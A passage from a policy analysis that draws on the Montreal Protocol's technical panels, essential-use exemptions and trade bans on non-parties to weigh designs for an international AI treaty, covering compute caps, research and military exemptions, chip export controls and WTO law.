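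TEAP's task force delivered its first estimate of the fund's needs six months after the formal request. If governments had asked an AI panel in January 2026 how long a task the best models could complete, and the panel had taken as long to respond, its answer would have arrived in July, two months after the measure reached its limit. The panel would have needed to commission harder tasks while still writing its answer.

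Governments could avoid part of the delay by fixing their questions in advance. For example, the panel could publish an efficiency estimate every quarter without waiting for a new request, and members would meet only to decide how to respond. Governments could also pay for a reserve of unpublished tests that no current model can pass. The UN panel's volunteers could not do this work in their spare time, and TEAP's volunteers are already struggling with questions that change far more slowly.

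### Disagreement about the danger

States sometimes reject the ozone panels' conclusions too. In 2025 the EU, Norway and Switzerland objected to the environmental panel's judgement that trifluoroacetic acid, a long-lasting breakdown product of some newer refrigerants, posed minimal risk. The United States, Kuwait, and Trinidad and Tobago warned them against politicising the science. But that dispute concerned a side effect. By the early 1990s no major government still doubted that CFCs destroyed ozone. By contrast, governments disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe at all, and a panel cannot settle that question by measurement.

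TEAP largely avoids such disputes because it advises on how to reach limits that the parties have already set. Its members call themselves "policy neutral". An AI panel could do the same for chip weights, where two governments with opposite views of the danger might accept the same measurement. This would be much harder for safeguards, because whether a protection that fails once in 10,000 attempts is good enough depends on how much harm one failure could do. The panel could report the failure rate and the cost of lowering it, and let the member governments decide what rate is acceptable. This would be slower than a simple approval, but would keep disagreements about danger from becoming attacks on the test results.

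### Committees with access to models

A workable design might have three permanent committees, on compute and chips, on misuse in biology and hacking, and on models that act against their developers' intentions. Paid staff would run the tests, and engineers from the AI companies would advise them but not vote on their own employers' products. The staff would examine unreleased models in secure rooms at the companies' sites, give detailed findings only to cleared officials, and publish a short verdict for the other members.

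The United States and China would have to let the same committee into their leading laboratories, and each might suspect foreign staff of spying, especially where a model was good at hacking. A less intrusive option is for each country's own institute to run the same tests, while the committee checks the methods and repeats some tests on publicly released models. Singapore's proposal to make testing methods comparable could help prepare for this. Governments would still depend on a rival's institute for the most important results, those for unreleased models, so they might accept the arrangement for choosing safeguards before they trusted it to police a ban.

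## How could exemptions for military and research AI be granted?

If an AI treaty banned training runs above a certain size, its members would soon want exceptions for safety research and for their armed forces. The Montreal Protocol grants most exceptions one at a time, for a stated quantity and period, whereas the main legal texts on AI exclude defence and much research altogether. The Montreal Protocol's method would suit safety research fairly well. It would work badly for military AI, because governments would probably accept at most a limit on the total amount of exempt training, without having to explain its purpose.

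### The essential-use test

In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties agreed on criteria for which uses could continue after a phase-out. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use is essential only if health or safety depends on it, or if it is "critical for the functioning of society", which can include cultural and intellectual life. It must also have no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment.

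Meeting this test does not automatically entitle anyone to new production. Users must already have taken every economically feasible step to reduce the use and its emissions, and existing stocks, whether banked or recycled, must be too small or of too poor a quality. The procedure has four steps:

1. A government nominates the use at least nine months before the parties' yearly meeting, or six months for halons.
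2. TEAP, the treaty's technical panel, recommends a quantity and a duration. It also reports on existing stocks, on ways to limit emissions and on what would bring alternatives sooner. Its report is due three months before the meeting.
3. The mid-year working group discusses the report, and the parties then decide.
4. The exemption covers the agreed quantity for the agreed period. In later reports TEAP considers which uses no longer qualify.

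### Inhalers, laboratories and strawberry fields

Asthma inhalers were the best-known essential use. Inhalers that deliver a measured puff used CFCs as the propellant, and a new propellant needed fresh clinical trials, so manufacturers could not all switch before the 1996 phase-out. The parties allowed the United States 385 tonnes of CFCs for inhalers in 2008, 282 tonnes in 2009 and 92 tonnes in 2010, as regulators approved replacements. Many of the new inhalers use HFCs, which the parties now also limit. Britain has the first inhaler with a propellant that causes little warming, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

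Laboratories needed a different arrangement because chemists use small amounts of very pure CFCs and similar chemicals as solvents and reference samples, and requiring a nomination for every bottle would have been impractical. In 1994 the parties therefore agreed a standing exemption with conditions on purity, labelling and packaging. Suppliers had to sell the chemicals in containers smaller than three litres or in glass ampoules of 10 millilitres or less. The parties could still remove uses from the exemption, and from 2002 they excluded three routine tests, including one for oil in water.

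The exemption for methyl bromide shows how large requests can weaken a ban. Farmers injected this pesticide into the soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Developed countries were due to stop using it in 2005, except for "critical uses". Under Decision IX/6 of 1997, a use was critical if losing the chemical would cause "significant market disruption" and users had no feasible alternative.

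For 2005, the first year of the methyl bromide ban, the parties allowed the United States 9,553 tonnes, about 37% of its 1991 level of 25,528 tonnes. This was more than the 30% limit of the two years before the ban, although part of the allowance had to come from stocks. The US allowance then fell every year, to 235 tonnes in 2016, the last year it received one. The exemption delayed the end of this use by more than a decade.

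The wording of the test probably contributed to the delay, since it counted commercial losses as a reason to continue. An AI treaty should avoid a similar clause, because almost any company that had to give up a large training run could show that this would hurt its market.

### Uses that nobody had to justify

The ozone treaty also excludes some uses outright. Its phase-out of methyl bromide does not cover quarantine, where the chemical kills pests in traded goods, or use just before shipment. In July 2026 TEAP's methyl bromide committee reported that the world had phased out 62,000 tonnes of the chemical, but that its concentration in the air had stopped falling because these uses continued. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the committee considers effective and safer alternatives to be available. New Zealand and China had cut their consumption sharply over the past decade,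 while India and Pakistan had increased theirs.

The treaty's definition of production also leaves out feedstocks, which are chemicals that factories use up entirely in making other chemicals. Recent findings suggest that feedstock emissions are much higher than experts had assumed. Sollberger and colleagues report that delegates in Nairobi in November 2025 could not even agree to invite voluntary data on halon 1301 made as a feedstock.

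The case-by-case exemptions have shrunk much further. In 2013 the head of the Ozone Secretariat still listed essential and critical uses among the treaty's remaining challenges. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026), the paper for the November 2026 meeting, describes no agenda item on nominations for either. This comparison is not entirely fair, because governments may have excluded the uses that were hardest to give up. Even so, only users who must reapply have to keep showing that there is no alternative.

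### Recycled halon for the armed forces

Armed forces used halons to put out fires in aircraft, warships and armoured vehicles, where a fire can kill a crew within seconds. Developed countries had to stop producing halons at the end of 1993. At their meeting that year, the parties decided that no essential use needed new production in 1994, because users could get enough from existing stocks.

These stocks existed because fire-extinguishing systems keep their gas until there is a fire, and most never discharge. When an owner scraps a system, a recycler can recover, clean and sell the gas. The parties made this easier by leaving recycled chemicals out of their national totals. According to a summary of the 1992 decisions by the Global Atmosphere Division, a government office, imports and exports of used and recycled chemicals do not count towards a country's consumption. The US Department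 of Defense built up its own reserve and drew on it for uses it considered critical.

Armed forces had a finite supply of halon and decided for themselves how to use it, so they never had to persuade other governments that a particular tank or fighter needed it. Nobody made new halon for them, so the ban on production stayed intact.

The drawback is now clear in civil aviation. Aircraft delivered this year could still be flying about 40 years after halon 1301 is due to run out, and their operators would then have to ask for new production. TEAP's fire committee told the parties in July 2026 that they might want to change the essential-use procedure, because other sectors that use the gas might also ask for new production.

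According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, India wants a simpler procedure that takes account of developing countries' needs. Australia wants owners to stop destroying usable halon, and the United States worries that some destroy it for short-term profit. In Nairobi, the parties had already encouraged governments to ease trade in recycled halon. The assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization has also asked for a revised date after which new aircraft must use a halon replacement. The large stock of halon had let the industry put off that change for three decades.

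### What AI law leaves out

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's convention on AI excludes matters of national defence. Each party may choose whether to apply the convention to its national security activities, such as those of its intelligence services, provided that it respects international law and its own democratic institutions.

Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the convention's exemptions for national security and most private companies to limit its effectiveness, but finds that such compromises made it easier for countries around the world to join. Many European governments preferred broad participation to a more ambitious text.

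The EU AI Act takes a narrower approach, based on a system's purpose. Article 2 excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether an army or a private company operates them. If a police force or a hospital later uses the same system for its own work, the law applies.

Both texts have separate exemptions for research. The convention exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The AI Act exempts systems and models made for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", as well as development work before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions.

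These clauses are reasonable in laws that mainly govern how people use AI. In a treaty that capped training, the research clauses would exempt nearly everything the cap was meant to control, because a developer trains a model before releasing it. A defence exclusion would weaken the cap almost as much, because a company could train its largest model under a military contract, then adapt it for civilian customers.

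### An exemption for safety research

None of the main AI treaty proposals borrows the essential-use test. The closest provision is in the annotated draft, which lets its council exempt harmless specialised systems but lacks the ozone treaty's conditions and expiry dates for exemptions.

Governments could still adapt Decision IV/25 to the draft agreement's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. A government would apply on behalf of a project on its territory and be responsible if the project broke the terms. It would declare the project's purpose, site, chips, kind of training data and the model's expected abilities. A technical panel would check whether a smaller run would be enough, and the parties would approve a quantity of FLOP and a closing date. Any FLOP unused by then would lapse.

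The ozone condition about stocks also has an equivalent in AI. Some developers have already published models trained above the cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b each took at least four times the permitted FLOP to train. A researcher who only wants to study a model of that size can download one, so the panel would ask why no existing model would do.

Suppose an institute wants to test whether leaving dangerous virology out of the training data keeps that knowledge out of a model, even after someone retrains it. The institute can't use existing models because it needs two that differ only in their training data. It asks for two runs of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. On 2,000 H100s working at half their rated speed, each run would take about 35 days.

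The panel would first ask for smaller pairs, at 10²², 10²³ and 9 × 10²³ FLOP. These runs fall below the ban, so they would need at most approval and monitoring. If filtering kept the knowledge out of the models at every size, the panel could turn down the larger request. If filtering became less effective as the models grew, the panel would have a good reason to test it at the larger size.

The parties might then grant 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for one year, at one monitored site. Neither model could leave the site, and outside testers would examine both. The institute would have to delete the unfiltered model after publishing its results. It would also have to keep the model's outputs on site, because another developer could use them for distillation. The ozone parties hardly needed such conditions, because CFC-11, unlike a model, cannot be copied.

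Companies might also describe ordinary product development as safety research, since a method that makes a model more reliable usually makes it more useful too. Banning any commercial use of exempted models would remove much of the incentive to do this. The parties could also set a yearly ceiling on total exemptions, to avoid repeating what happened with methyl bromide. Ten projects like this one would use 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate for the run that produced Grok 4.

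The ozone deadlines would need to be shortened. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer who waited nine months could match a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with only about 1.3 × 10²⁴. Delay would therefore make some exemptions unnecessary, but it would also hold up research into urgent dangers. The panel could decide smaller requests within a few weeks and leave only the largest to the parties. The draft's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP already has much the same effect as the laboratory exemption, because runs below it need no permission.

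### An exemption for a military system

Suppose a defence ministry asks for 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that finds and repairs weaknesses in its military networks. The table compares the ministry's application with the institute's.

| Question | Safety research | Military network defence |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the run necessary? | To learn whether a safeguard works at scale | To protect networks that the ministry will not describe |
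| Why won't an existing model do? | The two models must differ only in their data | The answer would reveal which weaknesses existing models miss |
| What quantity? | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two runs | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with no way to check whether less would do |
| What safeguards? | One monitored site, outside testers, no release | The ministry's own, which other parties cannot inspect |
| When does it end? | After a year, when the institute deletes the unfiltered model | When the threat ends, which no one can date |

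Besides the problem of secrecy, the parties would be voting on a tool that the applicant could use against them, because a model that can find weaknesses in its owner's networks can also find them in other countries' networks. The asthma inhalers exempted under the ozone treaty slightly damaged the ozone layer for everyone, but they gave their owners no power over anyone else.

The test for alternatives would also fail for military AI. Regulators could compare a CFC inhaler with a CFC-free one and decide that patients no longer needed CFCs. A defence ministry compares its system with its rival's, so a model that was good enough last year may not be good enough now. If both sides received exemptions, each approval would strengthen the other side's case for another.

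The United States and China would be unlikely to approve each other's applications on their merits. They might instead approve them in pairs, so that both countries got the same exemptions. The decisions would then depend little on whether an exemption was necessary, and other members would see the two strongest countries receive exemptions that they could not get themselves.

### Limits without reasons

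One partial answer is to set a yearly limit on the compute used for military training and let each government keep the purposes secret. If the limit were 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the simplest way to enforce it would be to limit the number of chips. About 160 H100s running at full speed all year would reach it. But an army would also want chips for inference, such as running finished models that analyse intelligence. If it had 5,000 H100s for this, it could use them for training instead and reach the yearly limit in 12 days.

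Inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference without seeing the work. Scher and colleagues propose starting with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, while engineers develop tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms that can make this distinction. They acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Defence ministries would probably be the last to admit inspectors, so checking a declared total might depend on on-chip mechanisms that do not yet exist in a form both sides trust.

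Governments could also copy the halon arrangement more directly. Armed forces would keep the models and chips they had when the treaty began, use them as they liked, and train nothing new above the cap. However, halon runs out, whereas a model's owner can make unlimited copies of it and improve it with small amounts of further training. A freeze would also favour whichever country was ahead on the starting date, so the others would have little reason to sign.

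Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest another route for systems in the third of their four risk levels, which only an international joint laboratory would be allowed to develop and run. Governments would no longer have to judge a rival's application, because no country would have such a system of its own. This would not work for systems that are valuable mainly because a rival lacks them, but it could work for defending hospitals, banks and power grids against hackers, since a government loses little if its rival's hospitals are safe too.

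The separate military protocol on their list would let governments agree on safety rules before settling how armies may use AI. Governments would still have to decide whether those rules covered military training runs in the meantime. They could apply the rules to every run, whoever funded it, and leave the use of finished models in war to the military protocol. A defence ministry could then keep its purposes secret, but could not train above the cap.

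## Would refusing chips to non-members bring states into an AI agreement?

A government that could not get an exemption for its armed forces might stay out of an AI treaty. The Montreal Protocol discouraged this by barring its parties from trading the controlled chemicals with states that neither joined nor kept to the limits. Nearly every country had joined within ten years. The trade bans probably contributed, though countries also had financial and other incentives to join. Several AI proposals would similarly refuse chips to non-members. That threat would persuade most countries to join if the United States and China made it together, but it would be much weaker if only one of them did.

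### What Article 4 forbids

UNEP's *Article 4* covers trade with non-parties in the chemicals, goods connected with them and the technology for making them. The table's last column follows the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a review by an organisation of mostly rich countries.

| Trade with non-parties | Rule | What the parties did |
|---|---|---|
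| The chemicals | No imports of the original CFCs and halons from 1990, and no exports from 1993 | Added similar bans for other chemicals |
| Products containing them | Draw up a list, then ban imports | Listed six kinds, including refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosol cans; the list took effect in May 1992, with bans due within a year |
| Products made with them but not containing them | Decide by 1994 whether a ban is feasible | Decided in 1993 that it was not |
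| Technology for making or using them | Discourage exports, and give no new subsidies, credit or insurance for equipment that would help production | Exempted equipment for recycling, destroying or replacing the chemicals |

The export ban in the 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 4* applied only to developing-country parties, so a European company could still have sold CFCs to a non-party. The parties closed this gap with amendments in 1990 and 1992.

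A state can also regain trade without joining if the parties decide, under Article 4, paragraph 8, that it fully complies with the limits and with that article, and has reported the data to prove it. The state must therefore refuse to trade with the remaining non-parties, as parties do. In 1993, non-parties had until 31 March to notify the secretariat and send their data, according to the Global Atmosphere Division.

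Paragraph 9 also treats a party as a non-party for trade in any chemical whose limits it has not accepted. In 1997, 163 countries belonged to the Protocol but only 72 had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment, so the other 91 counted as non-parties for the chemicals it added. The Kigali Amendment on HFCs has a similar trade ban, but it starts only in 2033, fourteen years after the amendment took effect.

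### Did the bans bring in members?

South Korea is the best-known case. According to the OECD, its factories supplied 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates put the cost of adapting well above any aid it could expect. But it also exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and Article 4 threatened its access to the American and European markets. It joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992.

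The threat that mattered most to Korean exporters was a ban on imports from non-members of goods made with CFCs but not containing them. The exporters cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, which left no detectable trace in the finished goods. In 1993, a year after South Korea joined, the treaty's technical panel advised against the ban because detecting such goods would cost far more than it was worth, and the parties never imposed it. If the threat influenced South Korea's decision to join, it did so while the ban was only a possibility.

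Countries had other reasons to join the Montreal Protocol. The OECD lists public concern about the ozone layer, the ten-year grace period, technical help, the prospect of aid, pressure from suppliers in member states, and announcements by multinational companies that they would abandon ozone-depleting chemicals. Of these, aid probably mattered least to South Korea, which later agreed to a request not to draw on the Multilateral Fund.

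Export markets were also changing for reasons other than Article 4. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, while Chinese firms that switched to CFC-free technology sold more abroad. The treaty's ban on importing refrigerators from non-parties had not yet begun, so it cannot have directly caused the fall. Some exporters would have had to give up CFCs even if their governments had not joined the treaty.

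Taiwan is in some ways a cleaner test, because it could not join. Most parties did not recognise it as a state, and it could expect neither a grace period nor money from the fund. According to *Environmental Policies and Countermeasures for Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2024), it still set up a working group in 1989 and ended its consumption of halons from 1994 and of CFCs from 1996, the same dates as developed countries.

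Britain had considered how to treat Taiwan if it did not comply. In an undated letter, Ian Fletcher of the Department of Trade and Industry argued that governments could apply the same restrictions to Taiwan as to any other non-party, though this would be unilateral action because the Protocol did not require it. Taiwan therefore had reason to fear for its exports. But the 2024 study credits regulation and cooperation between government and industry, and Taiwan may also have wanted to show that it could behave like a member. O'Connor (1991), in *Policy and Entrepreneurial Responses to the Montreal Protocol*, compared six Asian economies, including these two, and found that governments with quotas had cut CFC use very effectively, so the cuts were manageable once a government had decided to act.

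The order in which countries joined suggests that the trade bans were not enough for some of them. The bans, in Article 4, were in the treaty from the beginning, yet apart from Mexico very few developing countries joined before the London meeting of 1990. India and China, whose home markets could support their own CFC industries, held out for money. The OECD concludes that once the fund had brought them in, the market outside the treaty was so small that joining suited almost everyone else. UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body, studied Thailand, India and South Korea and similarly found that trade measures and assistance complemented each other.

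### Why joining pays only after others have joined

The economist Scott Barrett explains this pattern as a participation game in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Without trade bans, each state would rather let others pay to protect the ozone layer. With trade bans, a state that stays out also loses markets, and the size of that loss depends on how many others have joined.

In a model with ten equal states, members trade only with members, and outsiders only with outsiders. Each state loses 1 for every state it cannot trade with, and each member loses another 3 through restraint.

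| Other states that have joined | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 + 9 = 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 7 |
| 9 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 9 |

A state gains by joining if at least seven others are members, and is indifferent if six are. With the trade ban in place, universal membership is therefore stable, but so is having no members, because no state wants to join first, so adding a ban to a treaty does not by itself bring in the first members.

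The table leaves out the benefit of other states' restraint because a state enjoys it whether or not it joins, but this benefit does affect which outcome the states would prefer. Suppose each state's restraint is worth 1 to every other state. If all ten join, each gains 9 from the others and gives up 3 through its own restraint, so it is 6 better off than if nobody had joined. If eight join, each member gains 7, gives up 3 and loses 2 in trade with the two outsiders, which leaves it 2 better off. If seven join, the gains and losses cancel out.

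The ten could therefore agree that the treaty takes effect only when eight have ratified it. A state could then ratify without the risk of being bound by a treaty with only a few members. Once eight had joined, the last two would lose 8 by staying out and only 4 by joining. The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds rule for taking effect worked similarly.

The OECD describes the same mechanism as an "accelerator". *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) uses a more general model, in which governments decide in every period whether to join. As other states join, a government may join sooner, because more markets are closed to non-members, or later, because it benefits from the members' restraint without joining. A trade ban is meant to make the first effect stronger than the second.

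Chips would not fit Barrett's game exactly, because the game assumes each broken trade link hurts both sides equally, and a country that buys all its AI chips has far more to lose than the seller. If losing chips would lower its payoff by 6 and restraint would lower it by 3, it should join as soon as the suppliers do, even if no other buyer has. An AI treaty would then depend less on how many states joined than on whether the few that make chips and chipmaking equipment did.

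### What AI proposals would refuse

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a new International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions and leave each government to regulate companies and models. A jurisdiction would qualify if its AI rules and enforcement met an international standard. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export specialised hardware to those jurisdictions, and the organisation could make both bans a condition of certification.

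Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), an essay in the online publication Lawfare, proposes an agreement that would start with the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI and share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also stop non-members from undercutting either promise, possibly through export controls on AI hardware and cloud computing.

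The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes furthest, allowing only parties to own or operate AI chips, or the means to make them, where unsupervised use could lead to superintelligence (Article I). An earlier draft, annotated on the If Anyone Builds It website, would presume approval for chip sales between parties. According to the notes, it would not do so for chipmaking equipment because a country might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw with factories that could produce for many years.

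| Arrangement | What members refuse | To whom | How a state regains access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, Article 4 | Controlled chemicals and listed products | Non-parties | Joins, or proves that it complies |
| Jurisdictional certification | Imports that embody AI, and possibly exports of AI hardware | Uncertified jurisdictions | Meets the standard and obtains certification |
| Chips for Peace | AI hardware and cloud computing | Non-members that could undercut the rules | Joins and regulates its frontier AI |
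| 2025 draft agreement | AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Non-parties | Joins and accepts monitoring of its chips |

All three AI proposals resemble Article 4 but take their main models from elsewhere. Trager and colleagues look to civil aviation, shipping and the body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. O'Keefe's title echoes Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology. The draft agreement relies heavily on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

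Certification comes closest to Article 4 in one useful respect, because it rewards what a government does. This would matter especially for Taiwan, where TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement, names Taiwan among the countries whose participation it would need. But China would be a founding member, and would be very unlikely to accept Taiwan as a separate party. A rule that only parties may make AI chips would then forbid most of the world's production, unless Taiwan had a separate arrangement. An organisation that certified jurisdictions could include Taiwan without deciding whether it is a state, as the World Trade Organization (WTO) did in 2002 when it admitted Taiwan as a "separate customs territory".

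The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would be hard to enforce. Circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113 looked like any others, and a car designed with the help of an uncertified model would look like any other car. Customs officers would have to rely on paperwork or refuse almost everything that a modern economy exports. An import ban on AI services, which the MIRI team suggests, would be easier to apply because the model's supplier is easier to identify.

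### How far the threat would carry

Refusing chips could hurt outsiders badly because so few companies make them. The notes on the If Anyone Builds It website list the bottlenecks. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes most of them in production lines that perhaps two or three plants support. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. No ozone treaty member had comparable control over CFCs, which were cheap to make with widely known chemistry, as South Korea was showing in 1990.

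A country large enough to build its own chip industry has less to fear from being refused chips. China is slowly trying to replace each of its foreign chip suppliers, and a treaty that refused it chips would give it another reason to continue. China and India were in the same position with CFCs in 1989, though chips are far harder to make. The ozone bans also encouraged non-members to switch to harmless substitutes, but AI chips have no such substitute, so a country refused Nvidia's chips looks for other chips.

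Chips that outsiders already own weaken the threat for some years. The MIRI team expects these stocks to lose value as chips fail and become obsolete, and according to the notes, chips have a useful life of only a few years. That is short enough for a refusal to put pressure on a government that wants modern AI for its economy. But an outsider could still exceed the draft's limit on training. A thousand H100s at half their rated speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days. They would cost around $31 million at 2025 prices, and smugglers could supply that many. The OECD estimated that illegal trade in ozone-depleting chemicals reached 20,000 tonnes a year in the 1990s, and chips are worth much more per tonne than CFCs.

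A trade ban on chips would therefore work better for persuading governments to join than for containing one that refuses. The draft agreement's sanctions and sabotage are meant for governments that refuse, and Article 4 has no equivalent measures.

Outsiders could also rent chips remotely from data centres in member states, which the draft's trade rules do not forbid. According to the notes, monitors would watch those chips anyway, so a foreign customer could not use them for a banned training run, and members could cut off remote access later. But a government that can rent as much computing as its companies need loses little by staying out. For the threat of refusing chips to bring in new members, existing members would have to restrict rental too, which would cut off an outsider's hospitals and schools as well as its AI laboratories.

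Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, further weaken the threat of refusing chips. A non-member can keep running and adapting models that are already published, with far fewer chips than training would need, and members cannot take the files back. But running models for millions of users still takes many chips, and a non-member's models would fall behind if members kept improving theirs. If the treaty stopped everyone from building more capable models, members would have less to offer states that were considering joining.

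For this reason, the MIRI team would also offer incentives to join. Members would get access to the coalition's data centres for beneficial uses, and poorer countries would get technical help and support with costs. To stop states from joining only to collect hardware, the team would require any state that withdrew to help neutralise its chip clusters over the following 12 months.

According to the OECD, Article 4 was also meant to stop factories from moving to non-parties, and very few such moves are on record. AI companies would find it harder than most to move, since they need both chips and skilled staff. The draft agreement would forbid people in member states to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research abroad. The researchers themselves could still emigrate, and a few dozen of them would be more useful to a non-member than a large shipment of old chips.

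### Two leaders, two blocs

Barrett's ten states were equal, which is a poor description of AI. Suppose two of the ten are large. Losing trade with either large state costs any other state 4, while losing trade with a small state still costs 1 and restraint still costs 3. Each small state now has seven other small states to consider.

If both large states have joined, the small state is better off joining once two of the other seven small states are in. Staying out would then cost it 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, and joining would cost 3 + 5 = 8. If only one large state has joined, the small state is better off joining only once six of the seven are in, three times as many. Staying out would then cost it 4 + 6 = 10, and joining would cost 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, where the 4 is the loss of the other large state's market.

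If China stayed out of the agreement, it could also offer Huawei's chips and its own open-weight models to countries that Washington's coalition had refused, and form a second bloc with looser rules. Both blocs would then be stable, and companies in the stricter one would press their governments to relax the rules. China has shown that it can retaliate too. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, which chipmakers and many other industries need, and suspended them after President Trump and President Xi met at the end of the month.

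The Montreal Protocol never faced this problem in the same form, because the United States, the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union all accepted limits early on. Once India and China had also joined, no large market remained outside the treaty to support a rival system.

Two blocs could still be compatible if they borrowed paragraph 8 of Article 4. Each could treat countries in the other as compliant non-members, provided both blocs had the same cap on training and exchanged the data to prove it. Neither China nor the United States would then have to join a treaty led by the other, and a country that wanted no limits could not buy chips from either bloc. This would be much harder to arrange than in the ozone case, because a government can check a rival's tonnes of CFCs more easily than its training runs.

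### American export controls

The United States already refuses some chips to China without a treaty. It began restricting exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands also restrict equipment exports, and ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet machine to China.

The United States has since relaxed some of its limits on chip sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers there if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing license applications for chips of about that performance case by case, instead of presuming refusal. Sellers had to have the chips tested in the United States, and could ship China no more than half as many as American customers bought. The presumption of refusal still applied to Nvidia's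 newer and faster Blackwell chips.

Unlike Article 4, these rules set no condition that China could meet to gain access. They depend on a chip's performance and destination, so making its AI safer would not change China's status. That gives China a strong reason to build its own supply. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged large companies from buying even the weaker Nvidia chips that Washington allowed. Threatening to cut off sales puts little pressure on a government that already wants its companies to buy domestic chips.

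One government can also change its rules at any time. The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three groups, and those in the middle group could get more chips by reaching agreements with Washington. This came closer to a condition that other countries could meet, but the United States alone set the terms, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule four months later. The Montreal Protocol barred its parties from selling CFCs to an outsider in exchange for a better trade deal. A government deciding whether to limit its AI would need the same assurance that it would get chips by complying and could not get them any other way.

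Existing controls could help a treaty get started, since the exporting countries already have licensing offices and customs lists. The United States would have to give up using the controls for commercial advantage, and its 25% share of the H200 sales suggests this would be a real sacrifice.

### Would world trade law allow it?

A ban on selling chips to non-members would, on its face, conflict with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which binds all WTO members. Article I requires a country to extend any advantage it gives one trading partner to the same products of every WTO member. Article XI forbids most export and import bans, and Article XIII requires any restriction to apply to all countries alike. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans raised the same questions, but the OECD found that nobody had brought a dispute over them. Few countries remained outside the protocol,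 so few had a reason to complain.

Article XX's general exceptions include one for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health" and one for the conservation of exhaustible natural resources. Neither allows arbitrary discrimination "between countries where the same conditions prevail". Fletcher argued in his letter that a government's policy on CFCs was itself one of these conditions, so countries could treat places with different policies differently. This interpretation would help an AI treaty.

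The ozone parties could have used both trade-law exceptions, since the ozone layer is a natural resource and its loss harms health. An AI treaty would have to rely on the exception for protecting human life, which covers only "necessary" measures. To judge whether a measure was necessary, earlier WTO panels asked whether the country could reasonably have used one that restricted trade less. An excluded state could suggest an alternative, such as selling it chips with built-in monitoring. Members would then have to show that this would not work. They would also need broad scientific agreement on a danger that governments still dispute.

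Paragraph 8 makes the ozone treaty easier to defend. As the OECD notes, non-members that comply can keep trading, so the treaty does not discriminate on membership alone. The draft agreement has no such clause, so it would be easier to challenge. Certification would be easier to defend, provided that uncertified states had a fair chance to qualify.

Governments would more likely rely on Article XXI, the security exception. It lets a country take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain cases, such as when the action concerns trade that supplies armed forces or is taken during an emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, and ruled that panels may check whether such an emergency exists.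 When China complained about the American chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that national security was not a matter for the WTO. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear appeals since 2019, so a country that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the case unresolved.

The national security argument, however, fits a ban on chip sales to a military rival better than a ban on sales to Brazil or Kenya for failing to join the treaty. Using it against those countries would also signal that members regard them as threats.

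Article XXI also covers action under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security. If the United States and China led the treaty together, they could ask the Security Council, where both have vetoes, to require every state to refuse chips to countries outside the treaty. They could also ask WTO members for a waiver, which three-quarters of them would have to support. The members granted one in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, under which participating countries refuse to trade rough diamonds with non-participants. Bans on AI services would need a separate legal basis, because services fall under a different WTO agreement with similar exceptions.

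Treaties can also specify which agreement takes priority in a conflict. The North American Free Trade Agreement gave the dispute procedures of certain environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, precedence over its own. An AI treaty could include such a clause for disputes between its members, but the clause would not bind a state that had refused to join. That state could still bring a case, and its best argument would be that it limited its AI as strictly as the members did but had no way to prove it.

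## Should developing countries get more time or lighter duties?

A country with few AI chips and a small civil service might want to join an AI treaty but be unable to meet all its duties at first. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries at least ten more years to make nearly the same cuts as everyone else. An AI treaty could allow similar delays for statistics and licensing, but it could not safely delay limits on large training runs, because a single exempt country could host a run that the treaty forbids everywhere else.

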